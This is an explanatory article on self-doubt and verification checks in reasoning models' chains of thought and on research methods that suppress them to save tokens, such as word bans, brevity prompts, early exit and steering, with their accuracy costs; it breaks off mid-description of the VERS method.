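# Risks of suppressing self-doubt in reasoning models to save computation

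## How reasoning models check their work and why developers want less checking

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Much of this text moves the solution forward, but some of it checks results the model has already reached, for example by repeating a multiplication or substituting a number into the original equation. In English, these checks often begin with the word "Wait". Researchers call the tendency to start them self-doubt. Most checks change nothing, so several research groups have built methods that suppress them to save computation. A few checks do catch real mistakes, though, and the harm from suppressing those is harder to see than the computation saved.

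Language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Output is measured in tokens, and price and delay both rise with the number of tokens. The token count for a given text varies somewhat between models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that the same text comes to roughly 30% more tokens in its recent models than in those older than Claude Opus 4.7.

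### One useful check and one useless one

Suppose a hospital ward has 14 boxes of 12 syringes and uses 23 syringes a day. For how many full days will the stock last? An invented chain of thought might run like this:

> 14 boxes of 12 is 14 × 12 = 158. Wait, 14 × 10 is 140 and 14 × 2 is 28, so that is 168, not 158. Now 168 ÷ 23. 23 × 7 = 161, which leaves 7 over, so 7 full days. Wait, let me make sure. 23 × 7 = 161 fits into 168, and 23 × 8 = 184 does not. Yes, 7 full days.

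The first "Wait" starts a corrective check. Without it, the model would have divided 158 by 23 and answered 6. The second starts a confirmatory check, which uses about 45 tokens and leaves the answer at 7. A mistake in that check could have changed the right answer to a wrong one, which would be a harmful reversal.

Both checks begin with the same word and do the same sort of arithmetic. Anyone who wants to cut one as it starts has only the text so far to go on, and only the arithmetic in that text shows that 158 is wrong. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate rechecks like these from rethinking, where the model drops its plan and tries another. They found that the great majority of rechecks only confirm the earlier result, and they report saving up to 20.3% of tokens by suppressing rechecks judged unnecessary from past experience.

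### Where the checking comes from

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that the method is appealing because it is often hard to demonstrate how to reach a solution but easy to test the result. For example, a program can compare a maths answer with the known one or run tests on a code patch. The program grades only the result, so the model has to work out for itself how to reach it.

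The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a reward for correct final answers and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The procedure then scored each attempt against its group:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

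Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If all 16 keep to the format, the format reward cancels out. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If attempts that contain a check are right more often, training makes checking more common.

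But the score applies to the whole attempt. A correct solution with one useful check and five useless ones gets the same +1.73 as a correct solution with only the useful check, and all six checks share the credit. The formula doesn't penalize length as long as the attempt finishes within the token limit. This kind of training therefore encourages checks and only weakly encourages removing them.

The results fit that account. Over training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. The team counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their use rose to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. The team had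 doubled the limit on response length at about step 8,200, which may explain part of the surge.

The most famous example of a reasoning model checking its work comes from an attempt at an equation with nested square roots. The model broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," then started again from the same first step, squaring both sides. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, and the example ends before any error comes to light, so the check may only have confirmed work that was already right.

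Later work found that reinforcement learning does not create this habit. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They looked at 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model (one that has had only its initial training on text) that did not use the word. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the model still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. One of these models went from 10.8% to 91.4% correct and used the word only four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens.

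Models learn to use "wait" from their training data. Of 14 models that did not use the word at first and were then trained on other models' chains of thought, 13 began using it. In OLMo-3, an open model whose makers released its intermediate stages, "wait" was nearly absent after the first stage of training and appeared about 4 times per 1,000 tokens after the second, whose data included chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7, though a different version of the procedure, run from the same starting point, did not increase it. DeepSeek's case is compatible with the word coming from training data, since Guo and colleagues note that their base model had already been trained on a significant amount of reasoning text.

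Kou and colleagues measured checking by counting the word "wait", but a model can check its work without writing that word. Their training runs and the open models they traced were also small by commercial standards, and the problems were mathematical. Still, their evidence supports a more careful version of the common account, in which models inherit the habit of checking from text and some kinds of reinforcement learning then amplify it. Some of the added checking is useful. When Kou and colleagues planted an arithmetic error in OLMo-3's reasoning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences 47% of the time before reinforcement learning and 74% after it. The rate after error-free steps also rose, from 20% to 25%, so training increased false alarms too.

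### What checking costs

A model's chain of thought can be much longer than its answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. Customers do not see this text, but they pay for it at the same rate as the answer. In the guide's sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning.

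OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $50 per million output tokens for that model. The price table in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, $20 for Claude Opus 5.5 and as little as $0.50 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A 300-token check on Opus 5.5 costs 0.6 cents, which no single user would notice. But a company that serves a million answers a day, each with ten needless checks of that length, pays $60,000 a day for them. The same checks cost $1,500 on Haiku 5.5 at its lowest price, so the case for suppressing them is much weaker on cheap models.

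Checking also slows the response, because a model generates tokens one at a time and each check delays everything after it. These delays add up in an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Reducing the wait can cost money, as OpenAI charges double for Astra's fast mode. Needless checks can also use up the output limit before the model finishes its answer. Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that a model which reaches this limit while still reasoning returns a cut-off or empty response, and that the customer still pays for the thinking.

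Overthinking usually means reasoning that continues past the point where it improves the answer. *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common example from earlier work, in which a model spends hundreds of tokens on "2+3=?". DeepSeek's team acknowledged that DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, also overthinks simpler questions. A problem's difficulty seems to be a poor predictor of how much a model reflects. When Long and colleagues tested models on four sets of mathematics problems, every model had its largest share of reflective steps on the same comparatively easy set.

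Peng and colleagues had a second language model classify the answers of one mid-sized reasoning model, and it classed more than 80% of them as overthinking on each of three sets of mathematics problems. They acknowledge that this figure depends on the second model's judgement. A more serious problem is that their definitions can only be applied by someone who knows the correct answer. They define overthinking as needless steps after the model has reached the correct answer, and self-doubt as repeated verification of something already correct, which makes self-doubt wasteful by definition. The reasoning model has no answer key to check against, and the same tendency makes it recheck both a correct 161 and an incorrect 158.

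### Effort settings

Commercial models now let users adjust this tradeoff. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) discussed the model's adjustable effort levels in connection with business customers' growing concern about high AI bills.

Anthropic's documentation, *Effort*, describes five effort levels, which are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The level guides the model's behavior rather than setting a fixed number of tokens. At a lower level, a Claude model still thinks about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher one, and it may skip thinking on simple problems. The setting also affects the visible answer and tool use. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high, the default, and lowering the level where customers' own tests show that quality holds. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, one level below its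 predecessor. Max is seldom worth the money because it often brings only a small gain, and Anthropic cautions that on the older Claude Opus 4.7 it can lead to overthinking on some tasks.

Google's Gemini models have a similar setting, the thinking level, which runs from minimal or low, depending on the model, to high. Google suggests a low setting for looking up a fact, such as where DeepMind was founded, and the maximum for competition mathematics. It advises customers who want to save money or time to lower this level rather than put a tight cap on output, since a cap only cuts the model off mid-thought.

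OpenAI's guidance both discourages and encourages checking. *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra may test small coding changes more broadly than they require, and it supplies an instruction meant to prevent "repeated checks" by telling the model to repeat tests only when new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it. This rule is sensible, but it works only if the model registers a concern in the first place. *Using GPT-6.2*, written for the next generation, recommends starting with medium effort but says higher effort can help the model persist through the final checks on long or complex tasks. One of its sample instructions says "Do not second guess yourself", for cases where a detail is unclear and the model should state an assumption and continue. Another tells the model to check, before it finishes, that the work does everything the user asked for.

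An effort setting raises or lowers the total amount of work a model does. Lowering it can remove checks that would have corrected an error as well as checks that would only have confirmed the answer, and developers do not promise otherwise. Anthropic says that in long agent prompts at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check. The company does not report how often this happens or how often the skipped check would have mattered.

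Medicine has faced a similar trade-off for much longer. A doctor who attributes a patient's chest pain to indigestion and stops looking may miss a heart attack, an error clinicians call premature closure. But ordering scan after scan for an ordinary headache costs money and delays treatment, and one scan may show a harmless spot that leads to an unnecessary operation. Doctors have to decide whether to order another test before they know what it would show, even though the right choice is easy to see once the outcome is known.

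A developer who wants to save tokens is in much the same position, except that one decision affects millions of answers, most of which nobody reads. The developer needs to know which checks a reasoning model can do without, and how to tell if the wrong ones have been removed.

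## What self-doubt is and how often it corrects an error

Self-doubt can lead a model to recheck a correct result or a wrong one. Peng and colleagues limit the term to rechecks of correct answers, so only someone who already knows the answer can apply their definition.

Other definitions of needless reasoning also depend on hindsight. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts reasoning as redundant after the earliest step at which the model, if interrupted, would give its final answer. By this measure, between 41% and 52% of reasoning tokens were redundant in five models. The measure needs no answer key, but the final answer isn't known until the model stops. It also treats settling early on a wrong answer the same as settling early on a right one, although a better check might have helped in the first case.

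### Rethinking, hedging and low confidence

A check, which tests a result, often occurs together with a rethink, which changes the method. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a geometry problem that stated the area of a quadrilateral as 288. The model's check showed that its own coordinates gave the whole surrounding triangle an area of only 81. It worked out that the coordinates came from code meant only for drawing the figure, and then it started over, which was a rethink.

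How much rethinking researchers find depends on the models and on what they count. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million chains of thought from fairly small models they had trained themselves. They found a change of strategy in about 6.3% of the chains, and the changes seldom improved accuracy. Long and colleagues examined individual reflective steps in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and classed 40% to 58% of them as rechecks. The share was larger on easier problems.

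Hedging is stating uncertainty, as in "perhaps it is 7 days". A model can hedge without checking its work, or the reverse. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), a method for estimating how unsure a reasoning model is, therefore keeps separate lists of hedging words and checking words and bases its score on the ratio between them.

Low confidence concerns the probabilities from which a model picks its next token, and it may leave no trace in the text. A common measure is entropy:

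H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum runs over all of them. If only two tokens are possible, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when they are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%.

Models don't always reconsider when they are unsure. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that spontaneous changes of strategy were not reliably helpful even when entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was high. But when they prompted a model to reconsider its uncertain answers, its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, rose by 8.41 percentage points. Some of that gain may come just from having a second attempt.

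### Five possible results of a check

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of how checking affects answers. The study collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight open reasoning models working on five sets of competition-style mathematics problems. A separate language model recorded each line that offered an answer to the problem, and a program marked those answers right or wrong. Human reviewers examined 426 of the recorded answers and accepted about 94%.

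The team treated the text between one answer and the next as a reflection, which corresponds roughly to a check. Each reflection belongs to one of five types. In the syringe problem, where the right answer is 7 days, they would look like this:

| Answer before | Answer after | Example | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7, then 7 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 6, then 6 | Confirmatory |
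| Wrong | Right | 6, then 7 | Corrective |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 6, then 8 | Changes the answer without fixing it |
| Right | Wrong | 7, then 6 | Harmful reversal |

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also gave more answers per problem on the easier sets. Mistral's Magistral Small averaged 9.3 answers on MATH-500 and about 4 on the much harder AIME.

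The confirmatory group includes checks that keep a right answer and checks that keep a wrong one. If the right answer is 7, a model that goes from 7 to 7 has wasted some tokens, but one that goes from 6 to 6 has missed a mistake that a better check might have corrected. Checks on wrong answers are not unusual. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found that if a small Qwen model had been interrupted just before a paragraph in which it voiced doubt, it would have given the right answer only 42.6% of the time.

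Kang and colleagues also studied why models improve when trained on text full of checks that change nothing. They took correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of each, ending after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two ordinary language models on each version, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

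In a further experiment, the team varied the share of training solutions that contained a corrective check from none to all of them. The trained models got no better at correcting themselves. After a wrong answer, the next one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time, regardless of the share. The team explains the first result by saying that solutions with more reflection expose the model to more ways to solve a problem. If so, a developer who removes checks from training data may make the model's first answers worse, even if the same checks would do little while the model is running.

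### Checks before the first answer

This method doesn't separately count corrections made before the first answer. In the syringe example, the model corrected 158 to 168 before offering any answer, so Kang and colleagues would record only a right first answer followed by one confirmatory check. Some of the success they attribute to the first try may therefore be due to earlier checks.

Long and colleagues used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to label rechecks of intermediate results in models' chains of thought. Between 85% and 95% of these rechecks confirmed the earlier result. The other 5% to 15% found an error, several times the share among checks on complete answers.

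The rate can also fall outside this range. For their suppression method, Long and colleagues collected another 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, again labelled by GPT-5, and about 30% had found or corrected an error. This sample excluded unclear cases, and it used different problems and a different way of identifying rechecks. A developer therefore can't assume that a corrective rate measured on one set of tasks applies to another.

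*FoE* (2026) also suggests that earlier checks are more likely to fix an error. Of a model's responses to its own errors within the first solution, 67.1% were true corrections. In later solutions, 64.2% were fake corrections and in another 31.1% the model refused to correct the error, which leaves under 5% that were true corrections.

### Why checks miss mistakes

Many checks after the first answer only repeat the earlier reasoning. Chen and colleagues examined answers that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, rechecked before finishing. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing their formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

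The models could often fix these errors when prompted, though. The team took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the text off after that answer and prompted the model to reflect more fully. The prompt asked it to look for the cause of the failure, consider what would have happened had it acted differently, and adjust its strategy. This fixed 43 of the 62. The team chose only answers it knew to be wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same prompt would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

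A model can also write a correct check and then ignore it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step in a chain of thought affects the answer. They made small changes to the numbers in a step and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

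score = ½ × (|shift with earlier steps intact| + |shift with earlier steps altered|)

The researchers called a step decorative if it scored 0.005 or less, meaning an average shift of at most half a percentage point. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were over 30% of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one demonstration, the researchers altered numbers early in a solution and left a correct check in place further on. The model still gave the wrong answer. They then tried to make models use such checks by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it writes. At best, this recovered about 51% of the cases.

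Zhao and colleagues could remove the lowest-scoring half of the steps with little loss of accuracy, so decorative steps seem safe to cut. But they calculated the scores from the finished chain of thought and its final answer, after the model had already generated the tokens. They then trained another model on the shortened solutions, which saves tokens later but doesn't involve judging each check as it comes up.

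### When a check spoils a right answer

Harmful reversals are the best argument for removing checks, because cutting a check that would cause one saves tokens and improves the answer. Kang and colleagues found that further reflection usually helped on balance, but there were exceptions. On problems from the AMC, an American school competition, one eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 92.8% on its first answers to 90.7% on its final ones, a net loss of about seven answers out of 332.

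Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report much higher rates. They interrupted models after every step of reasoning and made them answer on the spot. If any of these interim answers was right and the final answer was wrong, they counted the case as harmful overthinking. Two text-only models lost a right answer this way on 20.3% and 22.1% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. On AIME 2025, the rate was 33.3% for both.

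An answer that a model gives when interrupted is weaker evidence than one it offers by itself. Chains of thought on AIME ran to several hundred steps, so each model had hundreds of chances to produce the right answer without having settled on it. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because in a separate comparison on problems with images, Caldarella and colleagues found more harmful overthinking on free-form questions than on multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess is easier. Still, in many of these cases the model may have come across the right answer without ever adopting it, rather than settling on it and then rejecting it after a check.

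Most errors in the image problems came from faulty logic or misread pictures, and arithmetic was rarely the main cause. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, even though herring would increase according to its explanation.

Shorter reasoning didn't solve this problem. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped models as soon as their interim answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row, the share of questions with harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. When they waited for five steps instead, it rose to 18.4%. Accuracy fell in both cases, probably because some models leave the right answer and later return to it, so stopping early can leave them with a wrong one.

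### Why rare corrections still matter

The share of a model's checks that correct an error depends heavily on how often the model is wrong, since a check on a right answer has nothing to correct. Most checks change nothing, but models may still need them for the cases where they are wrong.

A small net gain per check can still remove most of a model's errors, as the figures that Kang and colleagues published for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated DeepSeek-R1, show. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the model's first answer was right 476 times and its final answer 492 times. It gave an average of 6.34 answers per problem, so it made about 2,670 checks after its first answers. The net gain was only one right answer for every 167 checks, but it reduced the number of wrong answers from 24 to 8. This is one of the best results in the study. On AIME 2024, the same model gained only 0.4 points.

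An invented example shows how a corrective rate of 2% can have a large effect. Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems, gets 800 right at first, and then checks every answer five times. Each check of a wrong answer has a 13% chance of correcting it. The number of wrong answers left after five checks is:

200 × 0.87⁵ ≈ 100

The model made 5,000 checks and corrected 100 answers, so 2% of its checks corrected an error. One in nine of its 900 right answers depends on a check, and without the checks it would make twice as many errors. The 2% rate looks low because about 4,230 of the checks examined an answer that was already right.

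This calculation assumes that no check ever spoils a right answer. If 1% of the checks on right answers permanently changed them to wrong ones, the model would lose about 42 answers, more than a third of the gain. Real gains are smaller than the ten points in this example, averaging 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The example also assumes that the fifth check is as likely to catch a mistake as the first, which is doubtful because a model that has misread a problem will probably misread it again. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model had corrected 20% of its errors after one round of reflection and gained very little from further rounds. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving through the third round, reaching 68% and 61%. The paper attributes this difference to stronger models making fewer calculation errors and more mistakes in setting up the problem,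 which are harder to notice on a second reading. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

If only the first check in the invented example could correct errors, it would correct 26 answers, and a developer could remove the other four checks without losing any correct answers. Developers therefore need to know how the corrective rate changes from one check to the next, which an overall average does not show.

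A check can be useful without being very reliable. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified case in which a model checks each step and redoes any step it rejects. If the model accepts a wrong step with probability a and rejects a right one with probability r, then with unlimited retries, checking improves accuracy whenever a + r is less than 1. Accepting and rejecting steps at random would make a + r equal to 1, so the model only has to do better than chance.

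Suppose 90% of a model's steps are right when it first writes them, and its checks miss 60% of wrong steps and reject 10% of right ones. The share of accepted steps that are right is then:

(0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.93

Checking raises the chance of getting every step right on a ten-step problem from 35% to 49%. Yet 87% of the checks accept the step, and only 4% catch an error. The remaining 9% are false alarms, which do little harm in this setting because the model tries again. In a real chain of thought, a false alarm can lead to a harmful reversal, so a check must meet a stricter condition to be useful.

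Long and colleagues used a program to interrupt every recheck it detected and prompt the model to move on. Across three models, this shortened the reasoning by 11% to 13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. The models gave roughly 7% to 10% more wrong answers than before.

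## Ways to suppress self-doubt and what they cost on easy and hard problems

When Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck they could detect, their models gave more wrong answers. Other researchers have tried less drastic methods, such as banning the words that open a check, asking the model to be brief, stopping it when an answer looks certain, steering its activations away from doubt, or training it on shortened reasoning. Several report higher accuracy as well as shorter output. Some of those gains hold up, but others depend on easy problems, small tests or tight token limits. Accuracy losses tend to grow as problems get harder.

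### Banning the words that open a check

Before a language model writes a token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and it is more likely to pick tokens with higher scores. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) present NoWait, a method that sets the scores of certain words so low that the model almost never writes them.

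To choose the words, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and picked frequent words from its reasoning. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "verify" and "maybe", along with ordinary words such as "now", "other" and "any". They then banned every token that contains one of these words, including variants such as "WAIT". They checked for accidental matches by hand and left them out of the ban, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

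In the syringe example, the ban would stop the model from writing "Wait" after 14 × 12 = 158. The model might then divide 158 by 23 and get the wrong answer, or it might write "Let me recompute that", which the ban doesn't cover, and find the mistake anyway. Wang and colleagues show a competition problem on which Qwen3-32B still checked its work under the ban. It derived essentially the same algebra five times without the ban, but it still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations when the ban was in place.

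The accuracy results were mixed:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.25% → 95.50% | 73.33% → 71.33% | 66.67% → 68.00% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.00% → 96.00% | 70.00% → 69.33% | 59.33% → 62.67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.50% → 96.67% | 81.33% → 83.33% | 66.67% → 64.44% |

Accuracy rose in five cases and fell in four, while output shrank by 13% to 31%. Most of the accuracy changes are small. AIME has 30 problems a year and each model attempted them five times, so a change of two points is three attempts out of 150. The two AMC gains are harder to attribute to chance. Part of those gains may come from the token limit. The team marked any answer unfinished after 32,768 tokens as wrong, and a model that checks less is more likely to finish.

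The ban did worse on questions about images. Two models lost accuracy on all four test sets, by 0.11 to 7.25 points. The largest loss was on EMMA-mini, where the ban also removed the most text (60% of tokens).

Wang and colleagues also found that the ban hurts distilled models, which learn from text written by a larger model. On the easier AMC problems, three distilled Qwen3 models lost about as much accuracy as the larger Qwen3-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. They lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The team suggests that distilled models have learned the banned words as part of the structure of a solution and can't check their work properly without them. Distilled models are also usually small and cheap to run, so developers gain the least from saving tokens on them.

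A milder ban blocks "wait" only when the model gives it a low probability, for instance below 0.3. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* after noticing that models tend to give the first word of a reflection a lower probability when it merely affirms earlier work than when they reflect for other reasons. The ban shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% with nearly the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of reflection overlap in probability, so the ban also blocks some useful ones, but they expect the model to start those with another word.

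### Asking the model to be brief

Peng and colleagues classed most of one model's answers as overthinking and tried to reduce it with a prompt added after the question. They asked the model to look first for missing or ambiguous information and report any it found. If it found none, it was to answer the question "with the minimum number of tokens required."

Peng and colleagues report 37.1% shorter output and 3.6% higher accuracy across four models and three sets of mathematics problems. The accuracy gain is relative, equal to about 3.2 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from GSM8K-Zero, a set of easy questions that other researchers designed to expose needless reasoning. One model's accuracy there rose from 72.9% to 89.6%. On the harder MATH-500, three models lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points and the fourth gained 1.2, while all four wrote roughly a quarter to two-fifths less.

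These are good results for a method that is so easy to try. But the prompt does more than suppress checks, because its first part adds a check of the question itself. That check helped a great deal when information was missing. On one set of unanswerable formula questions, Qwen3-32B identified the missing information 98% of the time with the prompt and 36% without it, and used about an eighth as many tokens with the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the share of answers that the team's judging model classed as self-doubt rose from 5.9% to 17.2% with the prompt, while on MATH-500 it fell from 62% to 38.2%. Peng and colleagues attribute the increase on GSM8K to the early check of the question.

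### Stopping once an answer looks certain

An early-exit method lets the model reason normally until some signal suggests that the answer is ready, then ends the reasoning. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) lists several such signals, including the model's confidence, its entropy and whether its answer has stopped changing.

The best-known method, DEER, uses confidence. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, wait for the model to write "Wait" and replace the word with a prompt for a final answer. The model writes a trial answer, and the program computes its confidence:

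C = (1/n) × Σ max p

Here n is the number of tokens in the trial answer, and max p is the probability of the most likely token at each position. If C is above a threshold, usually 0.95, the program ends the reasoning and the model writes its answer. Otherwise, the program discards the trial answer and the model resumes reasoning where it left off.

Suppose the model writes a five-token answer in which it gives one digit a probability of 0.80 and the other four tokens 0.99 each. The average is 0.952, which is high enough for DEER to stop, even though the model assigned a one-in-five chance to alternatives to that digit. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in programming tasks, where long stretches of predictable code push the average towards 1, so the few uncertain tokens barely lower it.

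The timing of the trial may also favor stopping. *TERMINATOR* (2026) reports that a model's confidence rises to a peak when it first writes its final answer, then drops as soon as it begins to doubt. A "Wait" that follows an answer therefore comes when confidence is near its peak.

On four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, DEER cut output by about 30% to 43% and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) improved from 48.5% to 59.1% on 198 graduate-level science questions. But the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 82.5% to 77.5% on AMC, a difference of two problems out of 40. QwQ-32B also made three more errors with DEER than without it. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 shortened output only a little more and reduced accuracy significantly.

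The 2026 conference version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* extends the tests to 11 models and 10 sets of problems. On average, output was 19.1% to 80.1% shorter and accuracy was 0.3% to 5.0% higher. At least one of the gains in the earlier version came from cutting off harmful self-checking. In that example, the unmodified model reached the right answer, tried a second method, got a different result, and kept checking until it hit its length limit without answering.

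Giving the model fewer chances to stop also helped. When Yang and colleagues triggered the trial answer at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", the 14-billion-parameter model no longer lost accuracy on AMC, and its average accuracy rose by a further 3.3 points. But the saving fell from 43% to 31%.

Other groups read confidence from the model's activations with a probe, a small program trained to predict whether the current answer is right or what the final answer will be. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe saved 19% of tokens with no change in accuracy, and 24% with accuracy falling from 88.6% to 88.2%. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) went beyond mathematics. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the model's original performance. On the harder GPQA, stopping early saved 50% of tokens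 and also kept 97% of performance. At that rate, a model that had been right 90% of the time would be right 87.3% of the time and give 27% more wrong answers.

### Steering away from doubt

Steering can suppress a check even if the model would have phrased it in an unexpected way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, build their vector from a model's own solutions to 1,000 training problems. They split each solution into paragraphs and use keywords to separate ordinary working from checks and changes of approach. They then record the model's activation at the break after each paragraph, average each group, and subtract:

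S = average for working − average for checks and changes of approach

While the model solves a new problem, the program adds S to the activation at every paragraph break, which makes the model more likely to continue with ordinary working. When the team only lowered the scores of words like "wait", models produced more checks phrased in other words. Adding S reduced those checks too.

In the headline result, steering raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 67.0% to 78.0%. The model always picked the likeliest next token in that test, a setting that can trap small models in loops. When it instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, as users normally have it do, it scored 79.9% without steering and 81.6% with it. Most of the 11-point gain was therefore available from changing the setting, without suppressing any checks.

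SEAL's results on programming are stronger. With random picking, a vector built from mathematics problems raised the success rate of two larger models by 6.6 points each on LiveCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, and shortened their output. But QwQ-32B-Preview lost 1.1 points on the harder MATH-500 problems. In SEAL's tests, the strongest suppression of checks also didn't always give the best accuracy.

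Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how well SEAL's keywords identify points where the model reliably starts a check. They had the model continue ten times from each of 541 points identified by the keywords. At 93.3% of these points, it started a check in fewer than eight of the ten continuations. On average, it did so about one time in six. Whether a model checks a given step therefore depends largely on chance, and it may miss an error in one run that it catches in another.

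MATH-500 accuracy was 60.8% without steering, 73.4% with SEAL, and 78.4% with a vector built only from the reliable points. But these tests cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens, and in SEAL's own experiments the same unsteered model averaged 4,526 tokens on these problems. A good part of the gain over the unsteered model probably comes from more answers finishing before the cutoff.

### How VERS works

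Vitenko's VERS is the most useful of these methods for judging the downsides of suppression, because its tests cover multiple difficulty levels, model sizes and rival methods. It uses two auxiliary models. One converts an activation into a description in words, including what text is likely to come next. The other converts such a description back into an activation.

Vitenko took a single correct solution to a competition problem and found 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph opened with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At each break, the procedure was:

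1. The first auxiliary model described the activation.
2. Vitenko replaced the description's last paragraph, which predicted the coming text, with a fixed one predicting that the solution would simply continue.
3. The second auxiliary model turned the original and the edited description into activations.
4. Subtracting the original from the edited activation gave the change that the edit called for.

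Vitenko scaled the 35 differences to the same length, averaged them and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a fixed vector, N. While the model works on a new problem, the program changes the activation at each paragraph break in the chain of thought:

h′ = h + α·|h|·N

Here h is the activation, |h| is its length, and α sets the strength. In the smallest model α is 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation. The program does not add the vector at the first 256 tokens.

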